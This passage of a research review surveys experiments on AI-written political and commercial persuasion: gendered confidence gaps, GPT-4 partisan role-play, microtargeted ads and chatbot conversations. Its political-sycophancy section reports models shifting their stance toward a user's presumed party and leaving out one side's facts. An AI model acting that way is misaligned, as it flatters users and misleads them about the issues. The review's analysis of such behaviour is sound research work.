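In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) explicitly asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for targeted messages. They wrote 1,320 short texts for or against fossil fuels, aimed at men and women in four age groups. All three models used more confident language in texts for men, though the prompts didn't ask for this. Islam measured confidence by counting words that express certainty ("will", "must") against hedging words ("might", "could") on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the other two models had gaps of about the same size. On the two climate themes that Islam checked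 for emotion, texts for women used more caring language and texts for men expressed more approval of policies. Only Llama was significantly more formal with women. In a small side test, words about warmth were far more common in messages for people over 65.

The certainty measure is crude. It counts "can" as a hedge, so the slogan "Together, we can power progress" lowers a message's score, although few people would hear doubt in it. Neither audit compared the texts with what women or men write or prefer, so the audits show that models treat the groups differently, but not how inaccurate the stereotypes are. Measuring that requires text from real people, which He and colleagues and Nudo and colleagues had.

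### Political sycophancy

Neither of those audits used party as the label. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, although they measured political stance, not tone. They studied political sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its stance toward what the user believes or seems to believe. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 short, balanced news items. In one condition, the prompt described the user as a member of a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", but gave no opinion. In another, the user argued for one side without revealing any identity. Three judging models rated each answer from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

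Every model moved toward the views it associated with the group. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 moved most easily, with a gap of 15.8 points between its strongest shifts to the right and to the left, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3. When users stated opinions instead, Llama's answers differed by 10.3 points depending on which side the user took, while Kimi leaned slightly against the user. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion ($\rho = -0.76$), so a test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi look fairly resistant.

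Kimi can also follow the stereotype of a user's political identity over the opinion the user expresses. When a user described as a Committed Conservative made a left-leaning argument, Kimi's answer moved 6.9 points to the right. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did nearly the same. The judges agreed less with one another when a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction of the shift is clear.

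Users may find this kind of shift hard to notice, because answers slanted by identity looked more balanced than those slanted by a stated opinion. The share of answers that left out one side's facts was 9 percent with no information about the user, 20 percent when the model was given an identity, and 28 percent when it was given an opinion. The prompt may have partly invited the shift by telling the model that it was writing for a user with this background. A campaign would normally set the position itself, but if it adds a voter's party to the prompt to get the right tone, it should check that the argument hasn't changed too.

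### Online discussion after ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, people began using these models in political arguments as soon as the models became available. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns.

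Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative, judging by how often they used phrases that Democrats or Republicans favor in Congress. The shift was enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell, but only by about 1 percent of their average levels, and anger, fear, sadness and surprise hardly changed.

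Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, because comments that looked machine-assisted tended to echo the politics of the post they answered. Since most replies on such forums go to people on the same side, echoing would make both sides more extreme. But their method of spotting those comments is weak. On average, it put the chance that a comment was human at 29 percent, even though three of the four periods sampled came before ChatGPT existed. The overall trends don't depend on that method, but the 2022 midterm elections are another possible explanation for them, because ChatGPT was released three weeks later. The researchers found no similar polarization when they moved the supposed start date earlier, which makes the election a less likely explanation.

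## GPT-4 writing as a Democrat or a Republican

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test of whether an AI-written message persuades better when it sounds like the reader's party. In their late-2023 experiment, reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, GPT-4 argued about polarized issues as a Democrat, as a Republican, or in no particular role. They call this method partisan role-play, which means prompting a model to write with a party's language and beliefs without naming the party. They studied it partly because Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election that posed as liberal voters to turn other liberals against Hillary Clinton.

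### Three issues, argued both ways

The 4,955 participants were 2,501 Republicans and 2,454 Democrats. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read three messages, one each on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and the deportation of illegal immigrants. After each message, they answered four questions about the issue on scales from 0 to 100.

The researchers divided readers into eight groups, one for each combination of four kinds of author and two directions of argument. The authors were GPT-4 as a Democrat, GPT-4 as a Republican, GPT-4 with no role, and human political consultants. The "for" messages argued that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, while the "against" messages argued the opposite. Each direction mixes the two parties' positions, since the "for" messages lean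 left on vaccines and right on the other two issues.

GPT-4 sometimes had to argue against the usual position of its assigned party, for example by making the case for deportations as a Democrat. Its instructions were to use the party's language and beliefs, choose arguments that party members would find persuasive, and avoid openly revealing the party.

A role-play message was matched if GPT-4 wrote as a member of the reader's party, and mismatched if it wrote as a member of the other. Messages it wrote without a role were generic. The experiment can therefore estimate both the matching gap and the tailoring premium.

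### What matching added

The researchers report every effect as a difference in support for the "for" statement. A positive number therefore means that matching made "for" messages more persuasive. "Against" messages are supposed to lower support, so a negative number means that matching made them more persuasive.

Support was 1.71 points higher after matched "for" messages than after mismatched ones, and 0.58 points lower after matched "against" messages, so both differences favor matching. Compared with generic messages, matched "for" messages left support 1.23 points higher, but matched "against" messages also left it 1.28 points higher, which means they were less persuasive than the generic ones. None of these four differences is statistically significant. Averaged over the two directions, matched messages moved support about 1.1 points further in the intended direction than mismatched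 ones, and almost exactly as far as generic ones.

The table shows the results by issue, with signs changed where necessary so that a positive number always means the matched message persuaded more.

| The message argued that | Matched minus mismatched | Matched minus generic |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26 | +2.55 |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 | +1.48 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69 | −0.33 |
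| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |

Only two of the twelve differences, 4.26 points on rigged elections and 3.69 points on vaccine mandates, remained significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. On vaccines, matched messages did no better than generic ones, so a campaign would have gained nothing by tailoring. The whole gap arose because mismatched messages did about 4 points worse than generic ones. On rigged elections, matched messages beat generic ones by 2.55 points, but that difference was not significant after the correction.

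Hackenburg and colleagues describe the 2.44-point result for messages saying that elections are not rigged as similar in size to this gain. But by their sign convention, the result is in the opposite direction, so sounding like the reader's party seems to have made those messages slightly less persuasive, if it had any effect.

Both significant results came from messages with right-leaning conclusions. A separate analysis of Democratic readers suggests a possible reason. Matched messages moved them 3.71 points further toward believing that elections are rigged than generic messages did. A Democrat making this claim might complain about gerrymandered districts, while a Republican might complain about illegal votes. If GPT-4 changed the argument in this way, Democrats were responding to one that suited them, as in moral reframing, and the tone may have contributed nothing.

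GPT-4's generic messages, written with no assigned role, outperformed the consultants' messages by 3.01 points in the "for" groups and 2.35 in the "against" groups. All eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's advantage came from the right-leaning messages, which the consultants presumably didn't believe. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive. The consultants also worked alone and in an unfamiliar format, so a campaign team with weeks to prepare might have done better.

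### How small an effect the experiment could find

If the standard deviation is again 25 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 9,800 people per group. Detecting a 0.43-point difference, roughly how much personal data increased persuasion in later chatbot experiments, takes about 53,000 per group. Both figures use the earlier rule of thumb, with the more exact 15.7 in place of 16.

A study that also asked people's opinions beforehand would need fewer participants. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of $r$, the required number is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 3,500 per group for the 1-point difference and 19,000 for the 0.43-point difference.

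The role-play experiment had about 550 people per group and did not measure their opinions beforehand, although asking each person about three issues made the estimates more precise. The published results imply a standard error of about 1.1 points for each comparison of matched with mismatched messages in one direction. An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 3 points. The researchers had planned to detect somewhat smaller differences, but their calculation assumed 1,666 people in each comparison, and each had only about 1,100.

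Averaging the two directions narrows the 95 percent confidence intervals to about −0.4 to 2.7 points for the matching gap and −1.5 to 1.5 points for the tailoring premium. So GPT-4's role-play probably didn't add 3 points on average across these issues, but it could have added 1, which would matter to a campaign in a close race.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for judging role-play as a technique, because GPT-4 wrote only three messages for each combination of issue, direction and role. Another batch might have turned out better or worse.

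### Readers barely noticed the role

Having GPT-4 write as a Democrat or a Republican raised the share of messages that readers attributed to that party by only about 6 percentage points. According to the supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, readers thought a Democrat had written 51.1 percent of the messages in the Democratic role and 44.8 percent of the generic ones. They thought a Republican had written 41.6 percent of the messages in the Republican role and 35.4 percent of the generic ones. Overall, readers identified the party GPT-4 was playing 46 percent of the time. That is better than random guessing among the six possible answers, which included "independent" and "other", but much of this accuracy had nothing to do with the role-play, since readers often chose the same party for generic messages.

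That is a weak test of whether similarity persuades. If recognizing a fellow partisan made a message 10 points more persuasive, and role-play worked only through this recognition, matched messages would beat generic ones by about 0.6 points. An experiment would need about 27,000 people per group to detect that difference. The null result is therefore weak evidence about messages whose partisanship readers notice. It is more useful to a campaign deciding whether to tell GPT-4 to write like a partisan while hiding the party.

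The positions themselves probably misled many readers about the writer's party. Someone who reads a case for deportations is likely to guess that a Republican wrote it, however Democratic the language. GPT-4 may also have imitated partisans badly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to an off-putting stereotype. That would fit the poor affective alignment and caricatures that other researchers found in models' imitations of partisans. Nobody seems to have scored the emotional tone of these messages, though it would be easy because Hackenburg and colleagues have published all of them with their data.

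Suspicion of AI is a less likely explanation. Readers attributed 27.1 percent of the generic messages to an AI, compared with 25.3 percent of those written in the Republican role and 18.8 percent of those written in the Democratic role. If that suspicion made people resist, it should have weakened the generic messages most.

The instructions required GPT-4 to change its language, beliefs and choice of arguments all at once, so even a better imitation would not have isolated the effect of tone. A large effect could still have come from the arguments.

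### When people know which side the chatbot is on

Telling people outright that a chatbot favors one party is a much stronger treatment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used this treatment to test the reverse of matching. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three replies to change their minds.

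Before the conversation, some participants saw only a waiting screen, and others read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Republicans, for example, read that it included a lot of material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites. Half of the participants who were told about the training data also learned of ties between the opposing party and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Democrats, for example, were told about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and shown a photograph of the two men.

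Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning, a 23 percent reduction in persuasion (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 35), and by 0.86 after the one about Altman, a 28 percent reduction (16 to 40). The stronger warning lowered the share of people who completely abandoned the belief from 34.4 percent to 22.1 percent. The general warning made no clear difference, so bias against their own side seems to have put people off.

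On a 100-point scale, the loss from the stronger warning would be about 8 points, several times the gap between matched and mismatched messages in the role-play experiment. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, which may explain the loss. This fits the idea that mismatched messages work badly because they provoke resistance. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how they reacted.

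Still, ChatGPT kept more than 70 percent of its effect when participants saw a warning designed to discredit it. The warning also cast doubt on ChatGPT's reliability, whereas a leaflet in the other party's style doesn't tell readers that its author is unreliable. The experiment shows that seeming hostile makes ChatGPT less persuasive, but not whether seeming friendly helps, because DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT was on the participants' side.

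People can resist a chatbot on the other side without being warned about it. In another experiment, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party. The researchers had expected the opposite. But the experiment varied the side the model took, so people may simply have disliked its position.

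*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's party separately from its position. The 1,983 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each chose a political issue and described their view of it. They then talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

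The researchers found no sign that a disagreeing chatbot from either party weakened people's positions, compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. If people are more open to sources like themselves, the disagreeing chatbot from their own party should have weakened their positions more than the one from the other party. Feelings about the parties did change. On a 100-point scale, people felt 2.3 points colder toward their own party after one of its supposed members disagreed with them, and 4.3 points warmer toward the other party after one of its supposed members agreed. Most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

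So people noticed the party label, but it didn't make the chatbot detectably more persuasive. But Kim and colleagues designed the conversations to study polarization, and a chatbot that argued harder for its position might benefit more from a shared party.

A chatbot from the other party doesn't always put people off, either. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 partisans spend ten minutes asking a chatbot how typical members of the other party think about environmental policy. Their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, though a later study in the same series found that most of a similar gain faded within a week. The chatbots again somewhat exaggerated partisan views. The Republican one scored 3.1 on a five-point scale of support for green consumption, while real Republicans averaged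 3.7. It still corrected many Democrats, who had imagined that Republicans were even less supportive.

This is very different from persuading anyone about a policy, but it suggests that people's reaction to a chatbot from the other party depends on the chatbot's purpose. These participants had come to learn what the other side thinks, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants faced a chatbot meant to correct them and had just been warned that it was biased.

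### Softening the words without changing the argument

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports two experiments on news headlines that come closest to testing partisan tone on its own. In the first, 176 Republicans read ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal news channel MSNBC. The researchers had picked headlines that conservatives trusted least in an earlier test. Participants saw each one either in its original form or in a version where OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotive words with milder ones. For example, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism", and a "license" to discriminate became a "permission".

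The milder words made no detectable difference to how much Republicans trusted the headlines, thought they told the whole story, or were open to the writer's perspective. Trust rose by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Even the top of that range equals less than 3 points on a 100-point scale. Other conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the milder one as slightly less biased, but readers normally see only one version of a headline.

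In the second experiment, o3-mini could restructure sentences, lower the emotional intensity and use "a conservative communication style". Conservatives found these headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to consider the perspective, and liberals didn't react against them. But the rewriting changed the claims as well as the tone. The original text stated flatly that the president's order was a license to discriminate, while the new version reported that others viewed it that way and described the order as simplifying hiring regulations. A reader could reasonably trust the new version more because its claim is weaker.

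Feroz and Kunst also ran the first experiment on simulated readers. They gave six OpenAI models the profiles of the human participants and had them rate the same headlines. All six responded clearly to the milder words, including on trust. A campaign that relied on these models would have misjudged how real people respond to emotional wording, as with the simulated readers in the mood experiment described earlier.

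Chen and Eger used GPT-4o to add or remove emotion in arguments without regard to party, and also found that this often made no difference. People's judgment of which argument was more convincing stayed the same in 54 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the source of the arguments. In parliamentary debates, more emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In a set of German arguments on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt about twice as often as it helped. The right amount of emotion may therefore depend more on the subject than on the reader.

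Neither pair of researchers compared one party's characteristic emotions with the other's, and neither measured opinions about a policy before and after reading.

No experiment has yet done both while keeping the argument fixed. Such an experiment would need many messages on several issues, each written in a Democratic, a Republican and a neutral emotional register. Independent readers would first check that all three versions made the same claims. Democrats and Republicans would then each read a randomly chosen version, and the researchers would measure their opinions before and after. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 1-point advantage from tailoring would take about 3,500 people in each of the matched, mismatched and neutral groups, or roughly 10,500 in all. That is about twice as many as in the role-play experiment.

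## Advertisements matched to personality and politics

The best evidence that tailoring by a language model works comes from advertisements matched to personality and moral values, not to a party's tone. In 2024 two research teams reported that people found such advertisements more persuasive. A third team reported that year that GPT-4's political messages were no more persuasive when the model was given the reader's age, party and religion. The teams matched different traits and measured different outcomes, but much of their disagreement comes from comparing the matched messages with different alternatives.

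### Matching a reader's personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Most used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For example, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for an extraverted, enthusiastic person and another for a reserved, quiet one. Participants marked their preference on a scale with one advertisement at each end, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

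Among the first 120 participants, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned 0.40 standard deviations further toward the extraverted advertisement. The figure for openness was 0.36. When the team repeated the study with 471 people, the effects fell to 0.29 for extraversion and 0.16 for openness, as often happens when a larger study follows a small one. Matching to agreeableness had no detectable effect in either study.

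A scale with a matched advertisement at one end and a mismatched one at the other can show a difference between the two, but not whether the matched advertisement works better than a generic one. Only the last of the seven studies included generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, each tailored to the most distinctive trait of one of 297 participants, and the researchers compared these with generic ones. People who first saw a personalized Rome advertisement rated it 0.31 standard deviations higher than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For sneakers, neither difference was significant.

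The evidence for a premium in these studies therefore comes only from advertisements for a holiday in Rome. A holiday also has more features for a writer to choose from than a shoe does. The advertisement for extraverts promised bars and dancing, while one for people low in conscientiousness told them to forget about schedules, so the advertisements differed in what they offered as well as in style. The personalized examples printed in the paper are also all longer than the generic one, which may have helped them.

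Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested political advertisements in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. They took ten real British advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness, who like new experiences. For each reader $i$ and advertisement $j$, they calculated the mismatch

$$\left|\,z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)\,\right|,$$

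where $z$ puts both scores in standard deviations from their average. For every extra unit of mismatch, ratings of persuasiveness fell by 0.07 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.08 in another, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

These ten advertisements differed in more than style. Open people tend to lean left, so they may have preferred some advertisements for their politics. The researchers then reduced this problem by having GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite existing advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and showing each participant one version at random. With ChatGPT's versions, the effect of mismatch was 0.03 points, less than half as large as before. With GPT-3's, it was 0.01 points, just short of statistical significance. GPT-3 may have been bad at the task, because across all its rewrites the two versions barely differed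 in their estimated appeal to open people.

Even the larger effects are small for one reader. Simchon and colleagues argue that they add up, and estimate about 2,500 extra people "persuaded" per 100,000, using the count of ratings above the midpoint described earlier. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching. However, nobody in the rewriting studies saw the original advertisements, so the results don't show whether a campaign gains anything by rewriting them.

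Tailoring advertisements to neuroticism is close to emotional tailoring. People high in this trait worry more and feel overwhelmed more easily, so an advertisement for them presumably either plays on worry or soothes it. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements for people high in neuroticism and for people high in openness. After reading the advertisement written for openness, readers high in that trait were more inclined to buy the phone than other readers were (4.14 against 3.69 on a five-point scale). After reading the advertisement written for neuroticism, readers high in that trait were less inclined to buy than other readers were, but the difference was not significant (3.77 against 4.15).

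That comparison changes the reader and keeps the advertisement the same, so the first result may only mean that open people like new phones. The second result suggests that emotional tailoring could backfire, since a campaign that identifies anxious voters and appeals to their anxiety may put them off.

### Matching ideology and moral values

In the part of their work most relevant to politics, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write five speeches in favor of climate action, one for each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The fairness speech said that climate change hurts poor communities most, and the loyalty speech urged readers to protect the places and people they love. Both promised "a brighter and more hopeful future for all" and had much the same emotional tone throughout. The comparison therefore changes values and arguments while keeping tone roughly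 constant, which is almost the reverse of a test of emotional tailoring.

In the first study to use the speeches, 192 people each divided 100 points among them according to how persuasive they found each one. Someone one standard deviation more liberal than average gave 0.22 standard deviations more points to the care and fairness speeches. Ideology therefore accounted for roughly 5 percent of the variation in how people divided their points. Matching speeches to people's own answers about fairness, authority and loyalty worked about as well as matching them to ideology. Matching on care or purity had no detectable effect, although moral reframing often uses purity to reach conservatives.

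Another 196 people then read the speeches one at a time and said how much of $100 they would give to a politician who made each argument. For each standard deviation more liberal they were, people offered about $2 more to politicians who used the care and fairness speeches, relative to those who used the other three. Most of this effect came from the fairness and loyalty speeches.

In the strictest test, each of 320 people read only one political speech, about either fairness or loyalty, so nobody could compare the two. Readers still rated the speech higher when it suited their ideology (an effect of 0.23). The effect on donations fell to 0.08 and was not significant, though its confidence interval, from −0.14 to 0.30, does not rule out the earlier result. Participants were also mostly liberal, so the team had to drop its planned comparison of two ideological groups.

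These studies give reasonable evidence that liberals and conservatives prefer different moral arguments for the same policy. None of them included a generic climate speech. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching made messages more effective or mismatching made them less effective.

A more recent experiment on moral values measured opinions instead of ratings. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with Americans about transgender rights, using each person's answers to a questionnaire on moral values. With people who valued loyalty, it could talk about families who stood by a transgender child, and with people who valued authority, it could talk about the positions of medical associations. In one conversation, it nearly repeated a statement from the questionnaire when it praised a participant's compassion for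 those who suffer.

After about six exchanges, support for transgender people and their rights was between 0.09 and 0.29 standard deviations higher than in a control group that had no conversation, depending on the measure and the statistical method. Warmth toward transgender people rose by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. A week later, the estimated effect on warmth, adjusted for people's starting views, was about 2 points and no longer statistically significant. More than half the participants did not return for the second survey, so that estimate is imprecise.

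This is good evidence that the conversations worked, at least briefly, but little evidence about whether tailoring helped, because the control group had no conversation at all, as Crabtree and colleagues point out. To address this, they scored how closely each conversation matched the participant's values, and found larger immediate effects where the match was closer. But the closeness of the match was not randomly assigned. Someone who is already open to persuasion may talk more freely about what matters to her, and so give the chatbot more information to use in tailoring its replies.

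### A random message, the best message or the wrong one

Political scientists have usually studied targeting in which a campaign chooses among finished advertisements instead of writing new ones. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023), described earlier, tested this kind of targeting. The researchers first showed video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people. They used a program to work out from the answers which advertisement worked best on which kinds of people, then tested its choices on more than 5,000 others.

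Suppose an arbitrary advertisement moves opinion by 1 point. The targeted advertisements had about 200 percent more effect, so they would move it by 3 points. They had about 70 percent more effect than the best single advertisement, so that one would move it by about 1.8 points (3 ÷ 1.7). About 0.8 of the 2 points that targeting seems to add come from testing the advertisements and dropping the weak ones, which a campaign can do without knowing anything about individual voters. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used the comparison more favorable to targeting. Its control group saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden at random, so the measured benefit of targeting includes the benefit of avoiding bad advertisements.

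Testing is worth doing because campaign staff are poor judges of their own work. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford suggests that young, highly political staffers mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters.

The 70 percent advantage over the best single advertisement is still the strongest result in favor of political targeting, but it may not be typical. MIT News' *Study*, published by the university where several of the researchers worked, reports that the benefit differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment on a less common kind of campaign. The researchers also found that using up to four facts about each person worked no better than using one, such as party.

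The program in that experiment had data on how similar people had reacted to each advertisement. GPT-4 had no such data in the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. They described each reader to it using up to nine of ten facts, such as age, occupation, religion and party, and told it to use these to choose its "arguments, tone, and style". They produced mismatched messages by giving it the same instructions with false facts, and generic messages by asking it to persuade "a person".

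The average differences reported earlier are small, but the differences on some of the four issues are much larger. The table gives the differences in percentage points, calculated from the effects that Hackenburg and Margetts report.

| Issue | Matched minus mismatched | Matched minus generic |
|---|---|---|
| Support for NATO | +4.66 (significant) | −2.75 (significant) |
| Sanctions on China | +3.08 | −4.65 (significant) |
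| Digital privacy | −0.01 | +1.65 |
| Renewable energy | +0.27 | −0.66 |

The matched NATO messages moved opinion by 5.62 points, the mismatched ones by 0.96, and the generic one by 8.37. A researcher who compared only the matched and mismatched messages could have concluded that accurate targeting makes a message almost six times as persuasive. But a campaign that used matched messages instead of the generic one would have lost a third of its effect. Most of the studies of personality and moral values did not test a generic message, so they could have missed a loss like this.

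Knowing the reader may have made GPT-4 less persuasive because, as Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, the best case for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone, and fitting it to a plumber or a Baptist would then only weaken it. The model may also have misjudged or stereotyped its readers, as it may have done in the role-play experiment. Readers were 3 percentage points more likely to attribute a matched message to an AI than a generic one, perhaps because some of the tailoring looked artificial. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points on average, which was not significant, and no single fact worked better than the others. A campaign that knows only a voter's party would therefore have gained little from the other nine facts.

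Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked together on the personality studies, objected in a published letter that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns actually have this information. They noted that their study, unlike several the letter cited, had measured people's attitudes in a large randomized experiment. They agreed that richer data or better models might give a different result.

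A personality test may be a better guide than a voter file to which version of a message someone will like, but the voter file is the realistic choice for a campaign.

An average near zero can also hide a benefit for some readers. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than younger people. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers checked six characteristics and one could differ by chance. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* mentions a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no effect on average but affected turnout differently across groups.

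GPT-4 is now several generations old, but an experiment published in 2025 had a similar result. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had a language model argue against people's existing views on controversial issues. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the model wrote the strongest generic paragraph it could for one group and personalized the argument for another using their demographic data. The personalized messages were not clearly more persuasive.

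Generic messages from the newest models may be harder to improve by tailoring. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Better models might also tailor better, so the advantage of tailored messages over generic ones could grow or shrink.

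Two other well-known comparisons have little bearing on tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues report that people chose AI advertisements matched to personality about as often as human-made ones of the same kind (51 percent of choices), but chose AI advertisements built on universal appeals, such as authority or popularity, 59 percent of the time over human-made ones of that kind. These results don't show that universal appeals work better than personal ones, because nobody compared the two directly, and the AI advertisements with universal appeals came from much newer models and had AI-generated pictures. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders and found almost no difference on average, but only one of the 12 involved personalization.

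### Appeals written for the wrong person

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared matched, mismatched and generic appeals. In two experiments, 1,300 Americans each read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

Personalized posts were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiousness. Falsely personalized posts were tailored to someone who differed on all four, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. A campaign would usually make a much smaller mistake, because a wrong guess about a voter's party often leaves age and sex correct.

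In the first experiment, falsely personalized posts raised the least money, and personalized posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, personalized posts did better than generic ones, receiving 13.7 percent of the bonus on average compared with 11.1 percent, while falsely personalized posts did almost as well as generic ones, at 11.0 percent.

GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so a change in its writing can't explain the difference. The human writers in the first experiment were students and researchers trained in behavioral science, who wrote for all kinds of readers. Those in the second were ordinary Americans who wrote personalized posts for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. They may have known better what would move their readers. However, Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of personalization in human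 and AI posts, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

Readers' ratings again gave a different answer from their behavior. In the second experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts at 4.93 on a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, its generic posts at 4.94 and its falsely personalized posts at 4.55. Judged by these ratings, a charity using GPT-4.5 should never personalize, because even perfect guesses about its readers would gain nothing. Judged by donations to human and AI posts together, it should personalize even if most of its guesses are wrong. If it guesses correctly with probability $p$, personalizing breaks even when

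$$13.7p + 11.0(1-p) = 11.1,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.04.

The donations are better evidence than the ratings because people gave up money to make them, but the amounts were tiny. The premium of 2.6 percentage points is about a quarter of a cent per post. All six charities also appeared on one page and shared the same ten cents, so personalizing a post could shift money from the other five charities without making anyone give more overall. A charity that sends each person a single appeal might see a smaller gain, because there would be no other charities on the page to draw donations from.

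## What changes minds in conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can tailor its argument to a person by using information it already has about them or by responding to what they write. In the largest experiments on political chatbots, having information in advance made the chatbots slightly more persuasive, while several other changes to the chatbots had much larger effects.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, such as whether Britain should cut immigration to relieve public services. British adults rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their support again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but a February 2026 correction distinguishes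 responses from participants, so the figure is best read as the number of responses.

### What personal information added

The Levers study gave models personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the person's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second was to fine-tune models (train them further) on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating and explanation plus nine facts such as her age, education and party. The third was to use a reward model, a separate program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model used the personal information to choose which one to send.

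Personal information added an average of 0.43 points of persuasion across all three methods (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without it, the chatbots moved people by 8.5 points, so it made them about 5 percent more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The 0.43 points are the added effect of tailoring, compared with chatbots that had no advance information about the person but could still read her replies and answer her objections. They therefore measure the value of knowing about someone in advance, and the value of responding to her could be larger. A campaign might gain less than 0.43 points from tailoring, since it rarely has a voter's own explanation of why she holds her view.

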